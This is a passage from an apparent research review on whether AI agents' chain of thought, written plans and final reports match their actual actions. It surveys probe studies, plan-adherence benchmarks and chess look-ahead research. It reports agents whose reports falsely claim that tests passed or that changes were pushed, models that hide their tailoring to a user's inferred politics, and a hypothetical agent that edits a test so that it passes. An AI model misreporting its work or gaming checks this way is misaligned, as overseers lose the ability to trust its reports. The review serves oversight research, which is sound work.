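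METR's detector caught about 99% of the runs with trivial clues, but this may not mean that short plans can be detected in other tasks. The models couldn't solve those mathematics problems themselves, so a correct answer with no real working probably stood out. A coding agent that can easily do the repair honestly would show no such mismatch between its ability and its result.

METR suggests making bad behavior harder, so that the model has to reason in writing to carry it out. For example, a supervisor could question two copies of the model separately, so that they would have to coordinate on the same lie. This might be worthwhile for a database migration, but it's a lot of work for one line of rounding code.

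### Cues that arrive through tools

Planted hints are usually in the user's message, but a working agent gets much of its information from files, emails and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters, using 15 models with published weights.

In one of their scenarios, a model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with evidence available about the user's politics. The evidence came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the answer took the preferred side and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. They combined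 the two rates:

U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, V is the share of those answers for which the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning, and U is the share of all answers that follow the preference without that decision appearing in the reasoning. If half the answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 60% of them, U is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

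U was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, by between 0.03 and 0.21. Every model also stated the decision in its reasoning less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, by either route. Instructing the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the difference between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, this was hardly an improvement, because the difference narrowed mainly as a result of the models becoming less open about cues in the user's message.

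Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and judge whether the model had tailored its answer. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised the score slightly for cues in the user's message, but made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

The measure is strict, because a text that discusses the user's politics at length still fails if it doesn't state the decision to act on them. The models were also giving single answers to questions of opinion, and a coding task might turn out differently. But the agent would read the comment in the invoice program through a tool and would have to infer what to do about it, and the models disclosed the least under those two conditions.

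### Answers that come before the reasons

Researchers often look for rationalization with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five small models to predict the final answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored above 0.98 when the task was spotting anachronisms or judging social behavior. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

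They then steered the models toward one answer by adding a fixed set of numbers to their activations. Some of the steered models made up facts to support that answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed from that claim.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in actions. They predicted whether two reasoning models would call a tool, with scores above 0.9, before either model had written a word. One model, asked to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control, normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The strongest steering changed 11% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test.

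Neither experiment proves that the models had decided beforehand. A probe may predict a choice the model has not yet made, using features of the request that make that choice likely. The steering also continued while the models wrote, so it could have changed a decision that was still forming. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed activations just before a model named a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In a different setup, with a reasoning model and exam questions, the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the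 candidate about to be named.

The difficulty of the question explains much of this variation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that read only the text. When DeepSeek-R1 answered MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict its answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes and the monitor improved together. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model interrupted after its first reasoning step gave fewer than 4% of the correct answers it eventually reached.

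A hint can make a model's written reasoning matter less to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a test on 100 examples that counted the written steps that affected the answer. Adding a hint sharply reduced that number, even in the 37 examples where the model would have given the same answer without it. The total number of steps stayed about the same, so a reader couldn't have told from the length of the text that most of it no longer affected the answer.

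A routine plan is probably more like an MMLU question than a GPQA one. An agent that has seen thousands of rounding errors may settle on the repair before it writes the first line of its plan. The steps it lists can still be accurate, even if it chose them before writing. The reasons it gives are less trustworthy, because it would have acted the same way without them.

### Actions that depart from the text

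In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well an agent's moves fit the information it had. The agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a text map of 9 by 9 cells. At every step it saw the whole map, wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

They measured beliefs in two ways. Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, from activations just before and just after the reasoning. In separate runs, they also asked the model direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. To estimate what the agent wanted, they fitted a value to each situation so that the values predicted the agent's own moves as well as possible. The belief-action gap compares the best available move with the one the agent made:

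R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here s is the situation, a is the agent's move, T(s, a) is the situation that results, and g is its value. E averages over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by the probe's probabilities. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is beside the door, where moving right is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else, where moving right is worth 0. Moving right is then worth 0.8 on average. If the agent instead moves up, which is worth 0.3 in either place, the gap is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

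Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when it had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The gap narrowed without the agent's picture of the map becoming clearer. In situations the probes had not seen in training, their accuracy on the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. The size of the gap is uncertain because some of it may be error in the fitted values, which predicted only 29.2% of moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, against 25% for random guessing.

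To find when the agent committed to a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced a choice. They counted it as committed from the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. In 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the text, after an average of six changes of preference. The text stated a final choice in 753 of these decisions, and in all but one the preference had settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens. A supervisor reading the text during that interval would have found no stated decision, although forcing a choice would have revealed the move the agent had settled on. The supervisor could not have been sure that this move was final, because even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it later switched in 8.9% of cases.

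The written reasoning did influence the agent's moves. When Okcu and colleagues put the reasoning from one decision after the map from another, the agent gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that map. Adding one sentence in favor of the runner-up move changed the agent's preference every time the eventual move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Steering the agent's activations toward a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than steering them in a random direction.

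In three decisions, however, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. These cases suggest that the agent may not have used this knowledge when it moved, but they are not conclusive because the model was asked in separate runs.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found an even closer link between text and action. Their agents had to archive unlocked files while a background job kept switching locks on and off. The job announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked. Qwen3-8B aimed 22.8% of its attempted moves and deletions at locked files without reasoning, and about 2% with reasoning. Filler text of the same length didn't produce this benefit. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped in reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on that reasoning, even though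 it contradicted the record of events in the agent's own context.

This fits the argument from necessity, since the agent had to work out which files were locked each time. Earlier notes were less dependable because they kept affecting what the agent did after they had become outdated. In 75 cases, an agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times with the old notes in its context and 10 times without them. New reasoning reduced the 31 moves to 21.

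## Whether agents carry out the plans they write down

Mouseli and Moayedi's agents sometimes acted on notes that had gone out of date. Plans carry the same risk, because an agent writes its plan near the start of a task, before it has seen most of what it will find. It may take dozens of actions before it reaches the plan's last step. How much the plan still influences those later actions depends on what the scaffold does with the text and how the model responds when it reads it.

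### How a scaffold holds a plan

In a typical arrangement, the scaffold asks the model for a plan, saves the reply to a file, and puts the file back into the model's input before each action. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
plan = model("Write a plan for: " + task)
save(plan, "plan.md")
history = []
repeat until finished:
    action = model(task + read("plan.md") + recent(history))
    result = run(action)
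    add action and result to history
```

Nothing in this loop compares the action with the plan. The scaffold makes sure the model receives the text of the plan, but the model may not follow it.

Scaffolds implement written plans in different ways. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep a to-do list or notes file outside the context window and reload it later. An agent playing Pokémon used such notes to keep tallies over thousands of game steps and to continue after each context reset. For long coding projects, Anthropic used one agent to turn a product specification into a task list and another to build the features one at a time. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026), the files included a feature list, a progress file, and flags recording whether each feature passed its tests. These flags help with plan reports because they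 show which steps remain.

Other agents get their plan from the developers. SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, has a standing instruction to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such plans "advisory", because the scaffold does not enforce them.

### The argument that plans in plain language make agents safer

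In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents make AI much easier to control. They use the term for systems that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing list of observations. The language model selects the important observations and writes a plan for the next day, which the resident can revise as events occur. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking people to vote for him.

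Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see several advantages in this. Developers can state a goal in words, which avoids the mistakes they make when expressing it as a numerical reward. In one well-known case, a robot rewarded for the height of a red block's underside flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A language agent can also tell means from ends, so if its goal is to open chests, it will collect only as many keys as it needs. Anyone can find out what the agent plans to do by reading its memory. A less capable AI could do this too, and people could shut down an agent that was planning to seize power.

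Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated the size of the benefit by adjusting an estimate from Joseph Carlsmith. He had multiplied several probabilities to get about a 10% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence. They lowered some of these probabilities to reflect the advantages of language agents and got about 0.05%, or 1.9% with smaller reductions. Neither result is more reliable than the assumption that the sentences in an agent's memory determine what it does.

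Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent's architecture enforces the roles of its written beliefs and desires. But a loop like the one above only ensures that the model receives them. They considered whether the model might pursue goals of its own, and replied that nobody tells the model its outputs are driving an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first part of this reply no longer holds, since today's coding agents receive descriptions of their tools and instructions for using them. The second still partly holds for schemes too complicated to work out afresh at each call, but not for a motive as simple as making the test pass.

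They also discussed Turpin and colleagues' finding that biased prompts produce misleading reasoning, but expected language agents not to receive such prompts and could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. In Gema and colleagues' tests, however, the cues that biased the answers also arrived through tools.

Storing a plan in plain language makes it easy to read, and this is the strongest part of the argument. Experiments are needed to determine whether a supervisor can tell from the plan what the agent will do.

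### When the plan drops out of the input

Context windows are finite, and Anthropic notes that models recall information less accurately as the window fills up. Scaffolds therefore shorten the history. One way is compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent also gets back the five files it used most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter. If a lost detail is a condition in the plan, the agent continues without it, while a supervisor who opens the original file still sees it.

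Keeping text has risks too. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can store an unsupported assumption in memory and then keep using it in later decisions.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested what happens when a scaffold discards history. Their agent, built on the model Llama-3.1-70B, attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The test used 30 tasks with five runs each. With its full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When it kept only its basic instructions and the four most recent messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well gave a success rate of 20.7%, and adding reminders of the plan gave 24.7%.

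The agent had evidently lost other information besides its plan. A step such as "put the mug in the coffee machine" is of little use to an agent that no longer knows where it saw the mug. The scaffold can therefore preserve a plan word for word, and a supervisor can quote it correctly, even after the agent has lost the information needed to carry it out.

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta measured how much the plan affected the model's internal computation. They let the agent take one action and then asked it for a step-by-step plan, which stayed in its history. Afterward they replayed the same run, with the same actions and observations, but left out the request for a plan and the reply. Just before each action, they compared the model's activations in the two versions:

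contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

Here h_A is the list of activations with the plan in the history and h_B is the list without it. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a contrast of 0 means that including the plan did not change the direction. Over 80 tasks, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068.

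The Llama results suggest that the original plan soon becomes one influence among many, and that later text carries part of its effect. They don't show that the model had forgotten its plan after one step. The replay included the thoughts the agent had written while it could see the plan, so some of the plan's content leaked into the version that was supposed to lack it. The two histories also differed in length, which can itself change activations. And in a small test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the contrast grew to about 0.13 over the run instead of shrinking.

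### When the model reacts to the latest observation

An agent can also stop following a plan that is still in its input. The model chooses each action based on its whole input, and a new error message may affect that choice more than a plan it received forty steps earlier. Liu and colleagues examined this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, with four models and eight versions of the plan. In one version, they told the agent to start by running the program's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell with this version, and they think the long test output led it to work on problems with the test environment instead of the bug.

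Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely. Mehta and Datta found no such benefit when they repeatedly reinserted plans in ALFWorld. ALFWorld's household tasks produce much shorter outputs than software repairs do, so the agent may have had less to distract it from its plan.

Liu and colleagues also removed the plan. One model, Devstral-small, still mostly found the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch, in that order. When the researchers told it to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first anyway. Its training had apparently given it a routine that matched the standard plan. A supervisor who quoted that plan would usually have been right about Devstral-small's next step, but largely because the model was following its routine.

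Agreement between a plan and an agent's actions is weak evidence that the plan produced them. A better test is to change the plan and see whether the behavior changes, and such tests show that plans had some influence. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when their plan omitted that step than when they had no plan. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, but its success rate fell substantially without the plan.

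### How often agents keep to plans of their own

SWE-agent's plan came from its developers, and an agent might follow a plan it wrote itself more closely. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on four sets of tasks: household tasks in ALFWorld, software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena. The model first wrote a plan. The scaffold then gave it back to the model as text, in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and observing.

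A rule-based checker compared the plan with the actions. It ignored any step that was not an action and looked for a match for each of the others. A run passed only if every remaining step had a match in the declared order, although the agent could take extra actions in between. These are the shares of runs that passed:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
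| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets of tasks, but this leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software repairs, so the correct range is 12% to 45%.

Longer plans passed less often. In ALFWorld, 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps passed, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven steps and almost none with eight or more. Plans with goals and subgoals also rarely passed, doing so in at most 11.4% of ALFWorld runs.

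All-or-nothing scoring explains some of this decline. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete a four-step plan in 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs and a nine-step plan in 0.8⁹ = 13%. A supervisor who asked about the next step would still get a correct answer four times out of five. The decline in ALFWorld was steeper, so later steps seem to have been less reliable than early ones. One likely reason is that agents were limited to 24 actions and could reach that limit before finishing a long plan.

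It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, but most are so low that moderate errors would not change the conclusion that unenforced plans often fail to describe the whole run.

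Stronger models may keep to their plans better than the fairly small ones in these experiments. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets to the scaffold.

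### Measuring divergence in real work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied agents doing real work instead of benchmark tasks. They used records of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. Each session could contain a plan, a log of the agent's actions and a final report to the developer. To compare these, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each one into a sequence of action types, such as read, write, execute (running a command or test) and network (fetching something from elsewhere). They defined the divergence between a plan P and a log L as:

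Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

|P| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with or without other steps in between.

Suppose an agent plans to read, write, execute and network, and its log shows read, execute, write, execute. The longest common subsequence is "read, write, execute", which contains three of the four planned steps, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The extra "execute" in the log does not affect the score. A score of 0 means the agent took every planned type of step in order, and a score of 1 means it took none of them.

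Among the 2,646 sessions with both a log and a recoverable plan, the average divergence was 0.357. Agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps, so most of the divergence seems to come from dropped steps rather than reordered ones. Fewer than half of all sessions had a recoverable plan.

This measure misses some important departures because it records the type of each action but not its target. The four-line plan for the invoice repair becomes execute, read, write, execute. An agent that changes the test's expected total instead of moving the rounding produces the same sequence, so its divergence is 0. Long logs also lower the score. The typical plan had six steps and the typical log had 59 actions, so many planned steps would match an action by chance. The score can also be too high, because the language model that extracted the plans added steps that the agent had not stated. Kraishan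 and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found 33 such additions.

In 535 sessions, the agent kept a formal task list and also described its next steps in prose. The two overlapped only slightly, with an average score of 0.275, where 1 means complete agreement. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading some of the code. A supervisor who wants a plan report has to choose which one to quote, and the prose is probably the better guide to the next action.

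On average, the final reports referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A summary has to be shorter than the log, so this is not a fault in itself. But some reports also included claims that the log did not support. One stated that all tests had passed when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command.

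Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked whether each report was closer to the plan or to the actions:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the sequence of actions the report describes. In the earlier example, suppose the agent reports a write and a network step. Both steps occur in the plan in that order, but only the write occurs in the log, so Rep = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the agent's actions.

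Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was exactly 0, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the score rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and when agents had diverged most from their plans, their reports were typically closer to the plan.

Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. When the divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the log matches at least as much of the report as the plan does, and Rep can't be positive. Higher scores become possible as divergence increases, but the formulas don't require them to be positive, so the drift may well be real. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that the drift is not evidence of intent. An agent that writes its summary by rereading its task list would produce the same pattern. If it also answered questions during the task by rereading the list, its answers would be least accurate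 in the runs that had departed most from the plan.

### Making software enforce the order

Developers can also have the scaffold control the order of the steps instead of the model. The scaffold holds the list, gives the model one step at a time, and moves on when that step is complete. Oota and colleagues built four such programs, which they call executors. The predefined executor works through a fixed list. The sequential executor revises the remaining steps after each result if necessary. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and passes them to separate workers. The search executor writes up to four competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a judge choose the best run.

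With the predefined executor, a supervisor can look up the next step in the scaffold. The answer will be correct, at least about which step comes next, because the same list determines what the model works on next. Oota and colleagues did not run their checker on enforced plans, since the order holds "by construction". The written plan is part of what selects the actions here, which is close to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind.

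The guarantee doesn't cover finishing the plan. In ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed every step in 54% to 73% of tasks, and the hierarchical executor did so in 30% to 41%. On software repairs, the predefined executor completed the whole plan only 1% of the time. Its plans had about five steps, and it completed fewer than two on average before the budget ran out.

Enforcement also leaves the model free to choose the commands within each step. Suppose the scaffold gives the model line 3 of the invoice plan, which is to move the rounding to after the tax. The model could respond by editing the expected total in the test, and the executor would then record line 3 as done and go on to line 4. Developers could prevent this shortcut by making the test files read-only during that step, but they would have to think of it beforehand. Developers also can't learn from the executor why the model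 chose a particular command.

Enforcing the order doesn't seem to reduce performance much. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the predefined executor raised success from 48.0% to 55.6% in ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 37.2% on software repairs, compared with giving the model a plan as text. The much larger ALFWorld gain in the paper's abstract, from 48% to 92%, comes from the search executor, which gets several attempts. Extra attempts don't fully explain that gain, since three runs of the ordinary loop without a plan, with the same judge choosing among them, reached only 52.6%. But the search executor is the least useful of the four for plan reports, because nobody knows which plan will produce the result until the judge has chosen. It also has to start over after each attempt, which is impossible if the first attempt has already sent an email or deleted a database.

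### Honest changes of plan

An agent may depart from its plan because it has learned something new. Suppose the agent repairing the invoice program reaches line 2 and discovers that the rounding happens in a library that other programs share. Moving the rounding could break those programs, so the agent rounds in the invoice code instead. If it rewrites line 3 before making the edit, the plan is accurate again. If it makes the edit and leaves line 3 alone, the plan is out of date. In a worse case, the agent was never going to follow line 3, and the plan was misleading from the start.

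Oota and colleagues' checker compared the agent's actions with its original plan, so many of the failures behind the low pass rates for unenforced plans were probably sensible changes. A separate language-model judge scored how much of a plan the agent had carried out, and it was instructed to use the revised plan when the agent explicitly made one. In the developer sessions, departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work, since it did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

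Sticking to a plan can do harm. Liu and colleagues found some bugs that models fixed only when they had no plan. The standard plan included writing a test that reproduced the bug. The models wrote an incorrect test and spent the rest of the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the code.

For plan reports, requiring an agent to update its plan before it changes course is more useful than forbidding it to change course. The log would then show whether the agent announced a change before making it. It would not show whether the agent abandoned a plan because the plan had gone out of date or because it never meant to follow it, since both leave the same record. To find out, developers could rerun the task without the discovery that might have justified the change. If the agent still departs from its plan, the discovery was not the reason for the change.

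A scaffold could enforce the rule by comparing each proposed action with the current step and asking for a new plan when they don't match. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, with measures of compliance that trigger reminders or revisions while the agent is working. The comparison is hard to automate because something has to decide whether a given edit counts as moving the rounding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model the related job of deciding whether an agent's log supported the claims in its report. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36.

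## What an amortized policy contains in place of a written plan

The second build of the invoice agent has no written plan, so a report about its plans can be true only if it matches something that training put in the network.

### How a search becomes a policy

One way to make an amortized policy is to train a network to imitate a planner. Suppose a delivery robot has to fetch a parcel from a locked storeroom. In each situation a planner searches through possible sequences of actions and finds the best one, and the developer records only the first action of that sequence:

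| Situation | Planner's best line | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the locked door | unlock, enter, pick up, carry out | unlock |
| Outside the unlocked door | enter, pick up, carry out | enter |
| Inside, without the parcel | pick up, carry out | pick up |
| Inside, holding the parcel | carry out | carry out |

The developer then trains a network π(a | s), which gives a probability for each action a in situation s, to make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

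Loss = −Σ log π(a* | s), summed over the recorded situations

Here a* is the action the planner took in situation s. If the network gives "unlock" a probability of 0.5 outside the locked door, that row adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

The middle column of the table doesn't appear in this formula. The planner may have evaluated a route by the loading bay and rejected it as too slow, but the network never receives that comparison. After training, the robot fetches the parcel in the same four moves as the planner, although nobody gave the network a four-step plan. The network might still compute later steps internally. The loss depends only on the action the network outputs, so if representing the parcel helps it choose "unlock", training will favor a network that does so.

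### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used chess for a large test of how much planning a network can absorb in this way. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games played on Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, searched for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The researchers then trained transformers to predict the estimates. To play, a network scored each legal move and chose the one with the highest score.

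The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. One possible reason is that humans resign lost positions and programs play on. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the solution. AlphaZero, a program that searches, solved 95.6%, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorization can't explain the network's result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

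A policy that chooses one move at a time can carry out a winning sequence of several moves, so seeing such a sequence doesn't prove that the player had it in mind at the start.

This network is a partial exception to the rule that amortized policies have no rejected alternatives to report, since it computes a score for every legal move. It could truthfully report that it preferred a knight move because the predicted chance of winning was higher. But its training data did not include the continuation that made the knight move better, because Stockfish had reduced each search to one number. Networks trained with the imitation loss above don't have to predict even that number. In a comparison of small networks, the imitation network solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the one that predicted a score for each move solved 83.3%, mainly because the imitation network had far fewer examples to learn from.

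The lack of a plan became visible when the networks were winning easily. In one game, a network could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but gave a different check that led to mate in five. Both moves scored in the top bracket, so the scores did not favor the faster mate. On its next turn, the network had no record of the line it had started and might begin a different winning one. Ruoss and colleagues observed that it sometimes played somewhat randomly "rather than committing to a plan", and could end up drawing a won game. They worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. The network may have had no intention about how to finish the game that it could have reported if asked.

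### Recovering the later steps

The missing steps of the parcel example are easy to reconstruct. Start outside the locked door, ask the policy for an action, work out what situation the action leads to, and ask again:

aₜ = π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

T is a model of the world that gives the next situation after each action. Running a policy forward with T is called a rollout. Four rounds give the actions unlock, enter, pick up and carry out. In chess, the model also has to supply the opponent's replies, which can come from the same policy.

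A rollout of n steps requires n runs of the policy and a world model, which for most tasks is the harder part to get. Errors also accumulate, as they do over the steps of a written plan. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a rollout of twenty steps has only a 36% chance of being entirely right. A rollout also shows what the policy would do but not why, and it doesn't recover rejected options such as the route through the loading bay.

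*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared rollouts with reading an agent's internal state. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two agents, MuZero and Thinker, planned explicitly with a learned world model. A third, DRC, had no planning algorithm but behaved as if it planned. The fourth, IMPALA, showed no sign of planning.

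Chung and colleagues trained a separate network for each agent to predict its next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the predictor was given only the current position and action, and 87% when it was also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most in its search. For DRC and IMPALA, adding the agent's internal activations improved accuracy only moderately. Since the activations helped for both agents, the improvement didn't show that DRC had a plan.

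Rollouts, which are simulated runs of the agent, worked better than any of this. Predictors given rollouts of DRC or IMPALA were more accurate than predictors given the explicit planners' plans. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which was close to the real game. They then degraded the world model by making it smaller, making 25% of the agent's actions fail at random, or displaying the player's position inaccurately. Predictions of actions from rollouts generally lost more accuracy than predictions from explicit plans. An explicit plan shows what the planner will try even if the plan is based on a poor world model. But a policy run in a poor simulation encounters situations unlike any in its training, so it may behave in ways it never would in the real game.

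Chung and colleagues also predicted whether the agent would step on a certain blue tile within five moves. The tile had no effect on the score. DRC's and IMPALA's activations didn't help with this prediction, probably because the agents had no use for the tile and didn't represent it. Plan reports could therefore miss side effects that an overseer cares about but that training never gave the agent a reason to represent. A rollout can reveal such an effect if the world model includes it.

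For the second build of the invoice agent, the world model could be a copy of the repository. The company could let a copy of the agent run a few more commands there and see whether it edits the test. This would work well for one repair, since the copied files behave like the real ones, but less well for an agent that sends emails, because nobody can copy the person who answers them. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the company would also need several runs to learn which actions are likely.

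### Future moves inside a chess network

A rollout treats the policy as a black box. But a network might represent later steps internally, even if its training data contained only single moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they used the network alone, which picks a move in one forward pass. Leela's developers had trained this version on the results of searches by an earlier model, so it imitates a planner.

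The network is a transformer that gives each of the 64 squares its own column of activations, as a language model does for each token. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it might store information about the rook move in h4's activations while it is still choosing the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. They changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on both boards, and replaced the activations at one square of the original with those from the changed board. Replacing the activations at the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in this example, reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by as much as a fall in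 probability from 50% to 13%. The most damaging of 61 other squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

The researchers also found part of the route by which the later move affected the earlier one. One component of the network often carried information from the destination of the later move to the destination of the first. Setting just that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, made the network's choice much worse in more than 10% of puzzles. A simple probe could also read the later move from the activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe wasn't working out the moves itself.

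These results come from 22,500 puzzles chosen from 900,000 to make look-ahead likely. Each puzzle had one best line, which the network found and a weaker network missed. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compared several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this depended heavily on the position.

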